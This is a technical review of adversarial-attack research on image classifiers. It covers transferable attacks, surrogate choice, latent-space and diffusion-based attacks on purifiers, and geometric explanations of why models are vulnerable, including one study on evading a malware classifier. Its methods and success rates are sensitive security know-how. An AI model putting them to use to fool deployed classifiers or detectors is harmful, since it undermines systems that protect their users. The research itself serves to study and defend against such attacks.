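Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, separated direction from length. They used an attack on the source model only to find a direction, then moved along it until the target model made a mistake. They scored the average L2 distance this took as

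(distance for a black-box attack − distance for the transfer attack) / (distance for a black-box attack − distance for a white-box attack).

A score of 1 means the borrowed direction is as good as one computed on the target itself. A score of 0 means it is no better than a black-box attack that sends the target 2,000 queries. DIM's best score was 0.52, compared with 0.27 for the best of four ordinary white-box attacks, including I-FGSM and PGD. Attacks designed for transfer can therefore find better directions, not just go further. However, the ordinary attacks did better on images that needed only a small change.

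A study of malware detection allows a similar check on FGSM and PGD. Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, attacked a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. A random forest has no useful gradient, so they trained a small neural network to imitate its outputs and used that as the surrogate. The input was a list of 30 features of a Windows program, such as its size and number of imports, and ε limited how many standard deviations each feature could change.

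FGSM transferred better than ten-step PGD at all eight budgets. FGSM's success rate peaked at 52.9% (ε = 0.15) and PGD's at 45.2% (ε = 0.20). PGD's perturbations were on average 21% shorter at the same budget, but this doesn't account for the whole difference. PGD's perturbations at ε = 0.15 were about 16% longer than FGSM's at ε = 0.10, yet they fooled the forest slightly less often (43.7% compared with 45.4%).

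Alevcan and colleagues blame overfitting to the surrogate, but their figures don't establish this. Their transfer score is the success rate on the forest divided by the success rate on the surrogate. Dividing the forest success rate by this score gives a success rate of about 66% on the surrogate for both attacks at every budget. If that is correct, PGD was no stronger than FGSM on the surrogate, and the success rate there didn't rise with the budget, although the paper says it did. The reported success rates also include the roughly 12% of files that the forest misclassified without an attack. The study changed lists of features without building working programs from them, so it tests how perturbations transfer between two kinds of model more than how real malware would avoid detection.

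### Do flat maxima transfer better?

Many recent attacks deliberately look for flat maxima, places where the loss is high and stays high nearby. The shifted peaks in the RAP example give the usual reason. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* supports it with a proof. If a low "attack loss" means a successful attack, then roughly

attack loss on target models ≤ attack loss on surrogates + sharpness + difference between surrogates and targets.

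A flatter example reduces the second term. The bound isn't useful if the third term is large, and an attacker who knows nothing about the target can't measure that term. The paper therefore combines RAP with a varied set of surrogates.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two measures of flatness around an adversarial example x_adv. With x′ ranging over all points within a radius ξ, they are

zeroth-order: maximum of L(x_adv) − L(x′)

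first-order: ξ · maximum of ‖∇L(x′)‖₂

RAP tries to reduce the largest drop in the loss nearby, while an attack called PGN tries to reduce the steepest slope nearby, multiplied by the radius of the neighbourhood. Zhang and colleagues argue that RAP can get stuck at a poor peak if its radius is too small, and that PGN can settle in a small level area with steep ground around it, which they call "deceptive flatness".

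Their own attack, AFA, combines both measures. At each of ten steps it samples 20 points around the image and computes four gradients near each, for a total of 800. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the results were:

| Attack | Inception v4 | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 80.6% | 84.5% | 23.7% |
| PGN | 90.5% | 85.6% | 50.7% |
| AFA | 95.2% | 89.9% | 56.7% |

AFA clearly transfers best, but its success is weak evidence about deceptive flatness. In a first version based on the combined measure, the average step direction changed sign after about seven steps. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by adding the plain gradients from three of the four points to the formula, and success on other models rose considerably. With their reported settings, each plain gradient has a weight of about 1, while the flatness terms together have a weight of about 0.003. Most of AFA's advantage therefore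 probably comes from averaging many gradients, which variance tuning also does.

In the benchmark, too, the two best gradient-based attacks, MEF and PGN, look for flat maxima. They fooled the ViT 68.4% and 50.1% of the time, respectively. But GNP, a related method that also penalises steep gradients, fooled it only 16.9% of the time, little more than MI-FGSM. PGN also averages over sampled neighbours, which may explain much of the difference.

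A flat region is also useless to an attacker if the loss there is low. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, argue that attacks such as PGN gain flatness by settling for lower peaks. They blame purely random sampling, which produces gradients that point in inconsistent directions. In their method, each new sample is shifted according to the sign of the previous sample's gradient:

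new sample = current image + |random amount| · sign(previous sample's gradient)

The samples then lie mostly uphill from the current image, so their average should lead to a region that is both high and flat.

Flatness may partly be a side effect of a successful attack. In Walter and colleagues' PGD runs, sharpness almost vanished well past the decision boundary, where examples are also more likely to fool other models. Isolating the effect of flatness would require comparing examples with the same surrogate loss and perturbation length but different sharpness.

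### Newer methods and older baselines

New methods often look better than they are because researchers compare them with weak alternatives. The benchmark lists 21 gradient-based attacks after variance tuning (VMI-FGSM). Ten of them have a lower average than VMI-FGSM, and three of those are also below MI-FGSM, which dates from 2017. One of the ten, AdaMSI-FGM, replaces the sign with adaptive step sizes so that the search converges properly. Tao and colleagues adopted AdaGrad for the same reason. AdaMSI-FGM's average is only 1.6 points higher than MI-FGSM's.

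Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons, which they also found in other categories. Some papers on input transformations, for example, compared their methods mainly with gradient-based attacks, which tend to transfer less well. The benchmark isn't perfectly fair either, because it fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients computed. A method that computes one gradient per step could score lower than VMI-FGSM and still be the better choice for someone with little computing power.

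The ensemble results also contradict the paper's conclusion that four methods which adjust the surrogates' weights or regularise their gradients do better than a plain ensemble. Three of the four have lower averages than the plain ensemble. On the nine models outside the ensemble, the fourth is ahead by less than half a percentage point. A different method, which samples many variants of a surrogate from a probability distribution over its weights, is ahead by about 11 points. This suggests that more varied surrogates help more than more sophisticated ways of combining the same four surrogates.

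But some recent methods are far stronger than the old baselines. The best in the benchmark, OPS, combines many image transformations with random perturbations. Its success rate on the ViT was 90.6%, compared with 7.5% for I-FGSM using the same ResNet-50 surrogate and budget.

### The choice of surrogate

Changing the surrogate can improve transfer as much as changing the optimiser. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used ResNet-50s adversarially trained with different L2 budgets as surrogates. Their targeted attacks ran for 300 steps with a budget of 16/255, using momentum, random transformations and a blurred gradient. The loss was the logit of the target class.

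| Surrogate's training budget | VGG-16 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

CLIP is a model that matches pictures with written descriptions. A training budget of 0.1, spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, changes each value by less than 0.07/255. Training with this small budget nearly doubled the success rate on VGG-16 and raised it more than eightfold on the ViT.

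Making the surrogate more robust doesn't always improve transfer. Transfer to every convolutional network peaked at a robustness level of about 0.1, while the best level for transformers varied. Springer and colleagues suggest that a highly robust surrogate doesn't use many of the non-robust features that ordinary models use, so attacks on it don't change those features. The relabelling experiment fits this explanation, since new models learned almost nothing useful from perturbations made on an adversarially trained network. A little robustness may instead mainly remove the surrogate's quirks, as SAM appears to do.

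Transfer also depends on how similar the surrogate and the target are. Kurakin and colleagues found that I-FGSM examples made on Inception v3 fooled a retrained copy 46% of the time, a version with a different activation function 45% of the time, and Inception v4 33% of the time. Architecture made a larger difference in Zhang and colleagues' tests of seven smoothed attacks made on ResNet-50. These fooled ResNet-101, a deeper network of the same design, 98–100% of the time, three Inception networks 45–90% of the time, and a ViT 17–49% of the time. Much of these attacks' overfitting may therefore be to the architecture and not to one set of trained weights. Testing an attack only on retrained copies of its surrogate would not detect overfitting to the architecture.

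Similarity between models only partly predicts how well attacks transfer. Maho and colleagues tested 48 models as both source and target. Attacks usually transferred best between related architectures, but ConViT was an excellent source for attacking Twins, which has a very different design. One small transformer was a good source for every target, while another network was a bad source for all of them. For one example target, a randomly chosen source had almost a 50% chance of doing worse than the black-box attack.

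DRA, the benchmark's best method for modifying a surrogate, retrains it so that its input gradients match the directions in which real images of each class become more common. Attacks computed on a ResNet-50 modified this way succeeded 96.8% of the time on VGG-16 and 75.3% on the ViT, compared with 57.9% and 14.5% for MI-FGSM on the unmodified network.

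## Searching along the data manifold instead of the pixel ball

Most of the images that ordinary PGD can reach lie off the data manifold. An attacker can instead use a generative model, which learns from real images how to turn a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a new image. If the attacker changes the code rather than the pixels, the search can only return images that the model can produce. With a good model, those images lie on or near the data manifold.

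In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele compared the two kinds of search. They began with a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly, so that they could measure how far an image is from it.

### Letters with a known manifold

The dataset, FONTS, contains 28×28 images of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program randomly shifts, shears and scales each letter, and rotates it by up to 90 degrees in either direction. Six numbers describe the transformation. Together with the letter and the typeface, they determine every pixel, so the manifold is the set of all images the program can produce.

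Stutz and colleagues attacked classifiers trained on these letters with an L∞ budget of 0.3. They used a version of PGD that takes its steps with Adam, a standard optimiser, and stops as soon as the predicted label changes. For each adversarial example x_adv, they then searched for the closest image that the program could draw with the same letter and typeface:

π(x_adv) = dec(z*), where z* minimises ‖dec(z) − x_adv‖₂.

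Here dec is the drawing program and z is the list of transformation numbers. The distance from the manifold is ‖x_adv − π(x_adv)‖₂.

The closest image was almost always the original letter, so the distance from the manifold was about equal to the perturbation's length, ‖δ‖₂. If the manifold is nearly flat around the image and the perturbation makes an angle θ with the manifold, the distance is ‖δ‖₂·sin θ. A distance close to ‖δ‖₂ therefore means an angle close to 90 degrees.

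They found the same pattern on EMNIST, a large collection of handwritten characters. Because its true manifold is unknown, they approximated it with the flat surface through each test image and its 50 nearest neighbours. Much of an EMNIST image is constant background, so an attack that alters the background produces an image the data would never contain.

However, the distance is an imprecise measure of the angle. At 70 degrees it is still 94% of the perturbation's length, although the movement along the surface is about a third of that length. A random perturbation would also leave at nearly a right angle, because six directions are few in a space of 784 dimensions. Its distance from the surface would average about 99.6% of its length for the letters, and about 97% for the 50-neighbour surface. The measurements therefore show that PGD doesn't follow the manifold, but not that it avoids the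 manifold more than a random perturbation would. Restricting the search to the manifold and seeing how well it still works would test that better.

### Attacking the latent code

For the letters, the drawing program itself can serve as the generator. For real images, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator, a VAE-GAN, for each class. Its encoder compresses an image into ten numbers, and its decoder turns the numbers back into an image. A third network tries to tell decoded images from real ones, which pushes the decoder towards realistic output. The latent attack then solves

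maximise over ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η: L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with z = enc(x),

where f is the classifier and ζ is the change to the latent code. They set η to 0.3 and used the same optimiser as before. With the learned generators, they also kept each number in the code between −2 and 2, the range that most codes fall in.

Each step needs the gradient with respect to the code, which backpropagation obtains by continuing through the decoder:

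gradient for ζ = Jᵀ∇ₓL,

where J records how much each of the 784 pixel values changes when each of the ten latent numbers changes. Multiplying by Jᵀ discards any part of the pixel gradient that the decoder can't reproduce. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) analyses the simplest case, a linear decoder that computes Wz + μ. Changing the code by Δz then changes the image by WΔz, so every possible change is a mixture of the columns of W.

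The resulting changes were visible and meaningful. On FONTS, the attack rotated, sheared or shifted the letter. With learned generators, it made strokes bolder, removed the tail of a handwritten 8 or took the collar off a pullover. Ordinary PGD had produced patterns that looked like random noise.

Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold adversarial examples "significantly harder to obtain". They argue that a well-trained classifier's loss hardly changes along the manifold, so the easiest way to cause an error is to leave the manifold. Suppose the loss rises by 5 per unit of distance away from the manifold and by 1 per unit along it. An unrestricted search can combine both directions and gain about 5.1 per unit, so a search confined to the manifold would have to go about five times as far for the same increase.

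Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared pixel and latent PGD. They drew 60×60 images of curves and trained a ResNet-34 to tell whether each curve crossed itself. Their program can compute the true answer for any latent code, so they could generate as many labelled images as they wanted. After training on 66 million images, the network classified 98.75% of new ones correctly. Pixel PGD with an L2 budget of 0.15, which is very hard to see, cut this to 12.86%. Latent PGD never pushed accuracy below 94.8% at any of the nine budgets they tried, from 0.01875 to 4.8. Latent and pixel budgets use different units, but the wide range makes it unlikely that the latent attack failed only because its budget was too small.

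### Are on-manifold examples generalisation errors?

Stutz and colleagues argue that robustness to on-manifold examples is "essentially generalization", because such an example could have come from the same source as the test images, and misclassifying it is an ordinary mistake on new data. They trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and compared test error with the success rate of the latent attack. On FONTS and EMNIST, both fell as the training set grew. The relationship was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generators produced less realistic images. The success rate of ordinary PGD hardly depended on test error.

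Test error is the share of images that a model gets wrong, while the error rate under attack is the share for which the search finds a misclassified image nearby on the manifold. If a model misclassified only 1% of the manifold, but in thin bands that passed close to nearly every image, its test error would be low and the attack could still succeed almost everywhere. The latent attack of Kindermans and Staats raised the error rate from 1.25% to 5.2%, so it found errors on the manifold near some correctly classified curves, but not near most of them.

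The location of the errors also supports the generalisation account. Kindermans and Staats measured how far each latent code had to move before the true answer changed. Only 6% of ordinary curves were within 0.01875 of such a change, compared with 53% of the curves that the network misclassified without an attack. Errors from the latent attack tended to be closer to the true boundary than ordinary curves were, though not as close as the errors made without an attack. Many of the latent attack's errors looked ambiguous to people, whereas pixel PGD fooled the network on curves with obvious crossings.

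If on-manifold examples are generalisation errors, training on them should improve test accuracy. Stutz and colleagues tested this by using the latent attack as the inner search in adversarial training. On FONTS, test error fell substantially, especially with few training images. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and nearly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST. They attributed this to imperfect generators, and instead searched for the worst shift, shear, scaling and rotation of each image. This restored the gain and worked better than random transformations.

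Ordinary adversarial training, by contrast, increased test error. A network trained on pixel PGD examples needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many training images to match the accuracy of a normally trained one. Stutz and colleagues suggest that such a network has to learn noise patterns as well as letters. Adversarial training may therefore help or hurt accuracy on new images depending on the space searched for adversarial examples.

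### Putting a denoiser inside PGD

Small VAE-GANs can't reproduce detailed photographs. Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Their attack, Diff-PGD, keeps the pixel ball but changes where PGD computes the loss. At each step it adds some noise to the current image xₜ, removes it with the diffusion model, and shows the cleaned version to the classifier:

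cleaned = denoise(xₜ + noise)

xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ + α·sign(∇L(f(cleaned), y))),

where P is the usual projection and the gradient is taken with respect to xₜ. A pattern that the denoiser removes can't raise the loss, so the search has to find patterns that survive. Backpropagating through the denoiser uses a lot of memory, so one of their settings shortens the cleaning from 100 steps to four.

Diff-PGD returns two images: the final xₜ, which stays within the L∞ budget, and a cleaned version of it, which should look more natural but isn't constrained to that budget. Xue and colleagues report that Diff-PGD's images transfer better than PGD's and are harder to clean.

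*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reran Diff-PGD in 2026 and compared it with a closely related attack, PGDTransfer. The denoiser is random, so the same image can produce a different gradient each time. PGDTransfer averages the loss over five cleaning runs per step, while Diff-PGD uses one. Both attacks had a budget of 4/255 and 40 steps, and both targeted purifiers, which are defences that clean an image before passing it to a classifier. The table gives success rates, and the last column shows the average over five diffusion-based purifiers.

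| Cleaning step used in the search | No purifier | JPEG compression | DiffPure | Five diffusion purifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PGD) | 100.0% | 19.4% | 6.0% | 9.6% |
| Averaging neighbouring pixels | 51.4% | 35.8% | 7.4% | 16.7% |
| Added noise and blur | 72.4% | 39.4% | 7.8% | 19.4% |
| Diffusion, one run (Diff-PGD) | 69.0% | 67.4% | 49.0% | 56.6% |
| Diffusion, five runs (PGDTransfer) | 87.6% | 82.2% | 63.6% | 72.6% |

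The perturbations that survived the diffusion model in the search mostly survived other purifiers too, while those that survived a simple filter did not. Part of the gap in the last column must exist because the search and the targets all used diffusion models. But the diffusion-based searches also did much better against JPEG compression, which works very differently.

The gain did not require a larger perturbation. PGDTransfer's images had an average LPIPS distance of about 0.026 from the originals. LPIPS measures how differently two images affect a neural network's internal features, and is zero for identical images. But both diffusion attacks were weaker than ordinary PGD against the undefended classifier.

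Every target in this experiment used the same ResNet-50 after the purifier, and the attacker had access to its gradients. The results therefore measure transfer between purifiers and give no evidence about transfer to a different classifier.

### Searching Stable Diffusion's latent space

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, tested transfer between classifiers. Their attack (LTA) uses the encoder and decoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It encodes the photograph, optimizes the latent code for 150 steps with Adam, and decodes the result. Each step averages the loss over four random resizings and crops to avoid overfitting to one image size. Every ten steps, the attack slightly blurs the change to the code, which suppresses visible artefacts.

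LTA has no projection. It subtracts a penalty from the attack's objective when pixel values differ from the original by more than 16/255:

penalty = 10 · average over pixel values of max(0, |change| − ε).

If every value exceeded the limit by 10/255, the penalty would be only about 0.39, so a modest increase in the classifier's loss could outweigh it.

The table compares LTA with four other attacks made on ResNet-50, with results averaged over four other convolutional networks and four transformers. P2FA, BFA and GI-FGSM search pixel space, and DiffAttack uses a diffusion model. The typical pixel change is the root-mean-square change that corresponds to each attack's average PSNR, a logarithmic measure of image error.

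| Attack | Convolutional networks | Transformers | Typical pixel change | Viewers who judged the image original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GI-FGSM | 62.9% | 29.6% | 13/255 | 19.2% |
| BFA | 91.6% | 72.8% | 12/255 | not tested |
| P2FA | 94.5% | 68.1% | 12/255 | 11.5% |
| DiffAttack | 50.0% | 41.9% | 17/255 | 57.0% |
| LTA | 90.9% | 86.5% | 20/255 | 19.0% |

LTA transferred best to transformers, but P2FA and BFA did better on convolutional networks. Shaar and colleagues attribute the gain on transformers to the decoder, which favours smooth changes over fine texture.

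The comparison isn't quite fair, because LTA made larger changes. If every image had stayed within 16/255, the average PSNR could not have been below 24.05 decibels. LTA's average was 22.26, so at least some of its images must have exceeded the limit. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the average was 18.75, equivalent to a typical change of 29/255. Varying ε from 4/255 to 32/255 barely affected transfer, which suggests that the penalty doesn't restrict the search much.

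The size of the changes can't fully explain transfer, since DiffAttack also made large changes and transferred poorly. But within LTA, better transfer came with worse image quality. Removing the blurring, the averaging and the penalty raised the success rate from 89.9% to 96.8% and lowered PSNR to 19.87. Taking more steps also improved transfer and made the images look worse.

The generator also did not make the images look natural. In a small test, eight people judged whether single images were original or modified (last column). They judged 91.5% of untouched photographs to be original but only 19.0% of LTA's images, about the same as for GI-FGSM.

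### A resized image as an anchor

Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, attribute poor transfer to PGD drifting off the manifold, where they expect different models to disagree more. Their method applies an "anchoring" operation to the perturbed image before each gradient computation, as Diff-PGD does with its denoiser. By default, this operation shrinks the image to 90% of its size and enlarges it again. The method keeps a strict L∞ limit of 0.03.

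The method also changes the starting point, using three preliminary rounds before the main ten-step attack to search for a start that works on slightly altered copies of the surrogate. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ordinary PGD fooled 12 other models 15.2% of the time on average. The new start alone raised this to 20.0%, anchoring alone to 20.2%, and the two together to 28.6%.

Liu and colleagues then tried several anchors, all with the new start.

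| Anchor | Average success on 12 models |
|---|---|
| None | 20.0% |
| DnCNN, a network trained to remove noise | 21.3% |
| OFA-S, a compact diffusion model | 25.4% |
| Filter that removes fine detail | 25.9% |
| Rounding to fewer brightness levels | 28.6% |
| Resizing by 0.9 | 28.6% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 32.7% |
| Tiny-SD, a small version of Stable Diffusion | 33.1% |

The two versions of Stable Diffusion beat the crude filters by four to five points, but the other diffusion model and DnCNN, a trained denoiser, did worse than rounding. If closeness to the manifold were the main cause of better transfer, the generative models and the denoiser should all have beaten the crude filters. Rounding brightness values doesn't make a photograph more natural, and with few enough levels it leaves visible bands in the sky. A simpler explanation is that every anchor removes some of the faint patterns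 specific to the surrogate. DIM's random resizing also improves transfer, and it doesn't involve a manifold.

As further evidence, Liu and colleagues report that their attack shifts other models' internal features more than ordinary attacks do, and that the loss on those models stays high over a wider region. Both are signs of good transfer, but neither measures distance from the manifold.

The choice of cleaning step mattered much more in the purifier experiment, where replacing a simple filter with a diffusion model raised the success rate against diffusion purifiers from under 20% to over 70%. A perturbation can only get past a diffusion purifier if it still works after a diffusion model has processed it, but it may be able to fool another classifier as long as it doesn't depend on the surrogate's finest patterns.

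### What "on-manifold" means

*OMG-ATTACK* (2023) defines the manifold of a class as all the images that a perfect classifier would assign to it. By this definition, adversarial examples in the usual sense are all on-manifold, since their true labels haven't changed. A picture of a dog with a faint PGD pattern, for example, is on-manifold because it still shows a dog, but Stutz and colleagues would call it off-manifold. Readers therefore learn little about an attack from the term "on-manifold" unless the paper defines the manifold.

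When a generator defines the manifold, real photographs may not be on it. When Shaar and colleagues encoded and decoded their images without attacking them, the reconstructions had an average PSNR of 25.98, a typical change of 13/255. Passing a photograph through the generator changed it more than P2FA's complete attack did. Stutz and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when one of their generators produced a misshapen "A", and they acknowledge that such images are not strictly on the true manifold.

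The choice of generator also matters for defences. DefenseGAN protects a classifier by replacing each input with a similar image from its own generator, which is meant to remove adversarial patterns. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) broke it by searching that generator's latent space for an image close to the original that fooled the defended classifier. Because the generator could already produce this image, the defence was unlikely to change it much.

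Diff-PGD's bounded image and the anchored attack's output need not lie on any generator's manifold. Both attacks compute the loss on a cleaned image but return the uncleaned one. They also take sign steps, which can leave the manifold even when the gradient points along it, because taking the sign changes the direction. The latent attack's output stays on its decoder's manifold because the decoder produces the final image.

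An image can also stay on the manifold and change class. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) cites work that changed an image's true label by moving it along the manifold, and infers that adversarial perturbations, which don't change the true label, must move it off the manifold. The rotated letters are a counterexample, since an "A" can turn a long way and remain an "A". But limiting the change to the latent code doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same. Stutz and colleagues therefore require the original class to remain the most probable one under the true data distribution. They try to ensure this with a separate generator for each class, which works only as well as each generator has learned its class.

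Kindermans and Staats could check directly whether an attack had changed the true answer, because their program recomputed it after every attack. Larger latent budgets changed the true answer more often, for example by pulling a loop open so that the curve no longer crossed itself. Accuracy did not keep falling as the budget grew, partly because a large move could turn a difficult curve into an easy one. If they had kept the old labels, they would have counted many of the network's correct answers as errors. LTA uses one decoder for all classes and scores its images against their original labels. In its human test, people judged only whether an image looked modified, so the results can't show whether any of the images had changed class.

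## Why the gradients of standard models point off the manifold

PGD in pixel space follows the input gradient, and in a network without adversarial training, most of that gradient points away from the data manifold. Stutz and colleagues' distances show where the examples end up, but not why training produces such gradients. One geometric explanation concerns the decision boundary close to real images, and another concerns how much of the whole image space a network assigns to each class.

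### A decision boundary that hugs the images

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, picture all images of cats and guacamole as points on a flat horizontal surface halfway up a room, with the two classes arranged like the squares of a chessboard. When they trained a network on points arranged like this, its boundary lay almost flat along the surface, passing just below one class and just above the other, instead of forming the vertical walls one might expect between them.

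"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" argues that training shapes the decision boundary in two phases. The boundary starts in a random position, and updates come mainly from images on the wrong side of it. These updates push the boundary down where it is above the image manifold and up where it is below, so it soon lies close to the manifold everywhere. The paper calls this phase clinging. In the second phase, called dimpling, slower updates bend the boundary slightly under the cat images and over the guacamole images, the two classes in the paper's example.

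The dimples can stay shallow if the network's output changes steeply with height. Suppose the logit for "cat" changes by 100 per unit of height. A boundary 0.05 below a cat then gives that cat a logit of 5, or more than 99% confidence. With a slope of 10, the boundary would have to dip by 0.5 for the same logit, and bend much more sharply between neighbouring cats and guacamoles. The steep slope makes the data easier to fit, but lowering a cat by just over 0.05 then changes the network's answer. In this account, adversarial perturbations are small because the slope is steep, and they look like noise because they run at right angles to the directions in which real images differ.

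Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks trained on data lying on a line in a plane and on a plane in three dimensions. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, they tracked the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the two phases only loosely, because the distance was already small before training and other explanations of training could predict a similar curve.

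### Splitting a perturbation in two

To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild it. They treated the manifold around each image as flat and split PGD's L2 perturbation into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. They also ran PGD with every step confined to directions along the manifold, and again with every step confined to perpendicular directions. The angles below follow from their average length ratios, and the last two rows compare the distance each confined attack needed with the distance ordinary PGD needed.

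| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values per image | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimensions of the approximate manifold | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Angle between PGD's perturbation and the manifold | 74° | 80° | 80° |
| Angle for a random perturbation | 82° | 78° | 81° |
| Share of the attack's effect from the on-manifold part | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Distance needed on the manifold | 364% | 623% | 570% |
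| Distance needed off the manifold | 103% | 101% | 102% |

An attack confined to directions off the manifold has to go barely farther than an unconstrained attack, while one confined to the manifold has to go four to six times as far. The angle θ between the gradient and the manifold alone predicts most of this difference. If the loss is roughly linear, an on-manifold search has to go 1/cos θ times as far. The predicted ratios for the three datasets are 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5, close to the measured 3.6, 6.2 and 5.7.

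The angles are close to those of random perturbations. With a completely random gradient, an on-manifold attack would have had to go about 7.0, 4.9 and 6.5 times as far. On MNIST, PGD followed the manifold more closely than chance would predict, which Shamir and colleagues attribute to digits being easy to separate with a linear classifier. The experiments therefore confirm that the gradients are nearly perpendicular to the manifold, but they give little evidence that training caused this.

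Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, provide better evidence that standard models really are more sensitive to changes off the manifold. They added random changes of a fixed size to CIFAR-10 images, either along an approximate manifold or perpendicular to it. The outputs of ordinarily trained ResNet-18s changed more under the perpendicular changes.

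The flat approximation is also rough. Shamir and colleagues took its directions from the autoencoder's reconstruction of each image, and for CIFAR-10 these reconstructions were on average 7.88 away from the originals in L2 distance. Ordinary PGD needed to move an image only about 0.30 to make it adversarial.

The on-manifold and off-manifold parts of a perturbation look different. When PGD pushed an 8 towards 2, the on-manifold part darkened the segments that close the loops. On a picture of a plane, it coloured the grass blue, like the sea around a ship. The off-manifold part looked like noise. The norm also affects the appearance. In L2 perturbations, the largest changes tend to follow the outline of the object, whereas L∞ sign steps change the background just as much.

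### Another reading of the relabelling experiment

Shamir and colleagues use the dimples to explain how a network can learn from wrongly labelled PGD examples. Suppose the images lie on a surface at height 0, and the first network classifies everything above its boundary as "cat". This boundary passes ε below the cats and ε above the guacamoles. PGD lowers each cat picture by 2ε and raises each guacamole picture by 2ε, and the experimenter labels the lowered cats "guacamole" and the raised guacamoles "cat".

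A second network, trained only on these pictures, first moves its boundary close to their new positions and then bends it away from them by ε. The boundary ends up at −ε where the cat pictures are and at +ε where the guacamole pictures are, just as in the first network. An unaltered cat picture at height 0 is above the boundary, so the second network classifies it correctly. This explanation does not require the perturbation to contain a pattern found in real guacamole.

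The explanation depends on how far the second boundary moves. A completely flat boundary at height 0 would also separate the altered images, and it would be 2ε from each of them, twice the distance in Shamir's version. But unaltered images would then lie exactly on the boundary, where the network favors neither class. Clinging and dimpling might prevent this, but Shamir and colleagues illustrated the argument with a schematic drawing and did not measure the second network's boundary.

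Nakkiran's non-transferring examples are another problem for the geometric explanation. They also cross the first network's boundary and have the wrong labels, so the same reasoning suggests that a new network trained on them should learn something about the real classes, but it learned almost nothing. The geometric explanation could still be right if Nakkiran's attack moves different images in different directions, so that the new network has no common direction to learn. It would then need an extra assumption about which directions networks learn easily, and the feature account already includes one.

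### How many dimensions a class fills

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images in the whole image space to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. The cat manifold of an ordinary network contains most photographs of cats, but also any static that the network confidently labels "cat".

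They sample this set with a search much like PGD, but without a norm ball. It starts from an image of uniform random noise, takes gradient steps that raise the log-probability of the class, clips the pixel values to the valid range, and stops when the probability passes 0.9. They estimate the dimension of the set from up to a million samples.

Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ of the samples along their principal directions:

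participation ratio = (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ².

The participation ratio measures how many directions the samples spread out in widely. Variances of 1, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give only 1.4, because most of the spread is in one direction. The ratio differs from the set's dimension in the ordinary sense, which is the full 3,072 for any of these networks, because a small enough change in any direction normally leaves the probability above 0.9.

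The second measure compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour, r₁, with its distance to the next nearest, r₂. On a d-dimensional surface, the median of r₂/r₁ is 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with d, so Salvatore and colleagues treat the large estimates of d as lower bounds.

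For an ordinary CIFAR-10 WideResNet, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, and the neighbour method gave at least 500. For natural images of one class, the two methods gave about 10 and 20, respectively. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50's participation ratio exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP's ratio exceeded 135,000 and was about the same for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters.

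Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. Networks confidently assign a class to far more images than people would. The researchers propose that adversarial examples exist because each class fills so much of image space that every image is close to every class.

### From dimension to distance

They make the idea precise by replacing the perceptual manifold with a d-dimensional ellipsoid, randomly placed in a D-dimensional cube of images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

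(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii.

Both terms come from the difference between two random points. Each coordinate of a uniform point between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the difference between two points has a variance of 1/6 in each coordinate. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d directions, so the squared distance in those directions adds up to (D − d)/6. In the other d directions, the random image is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers the first R of that distance.

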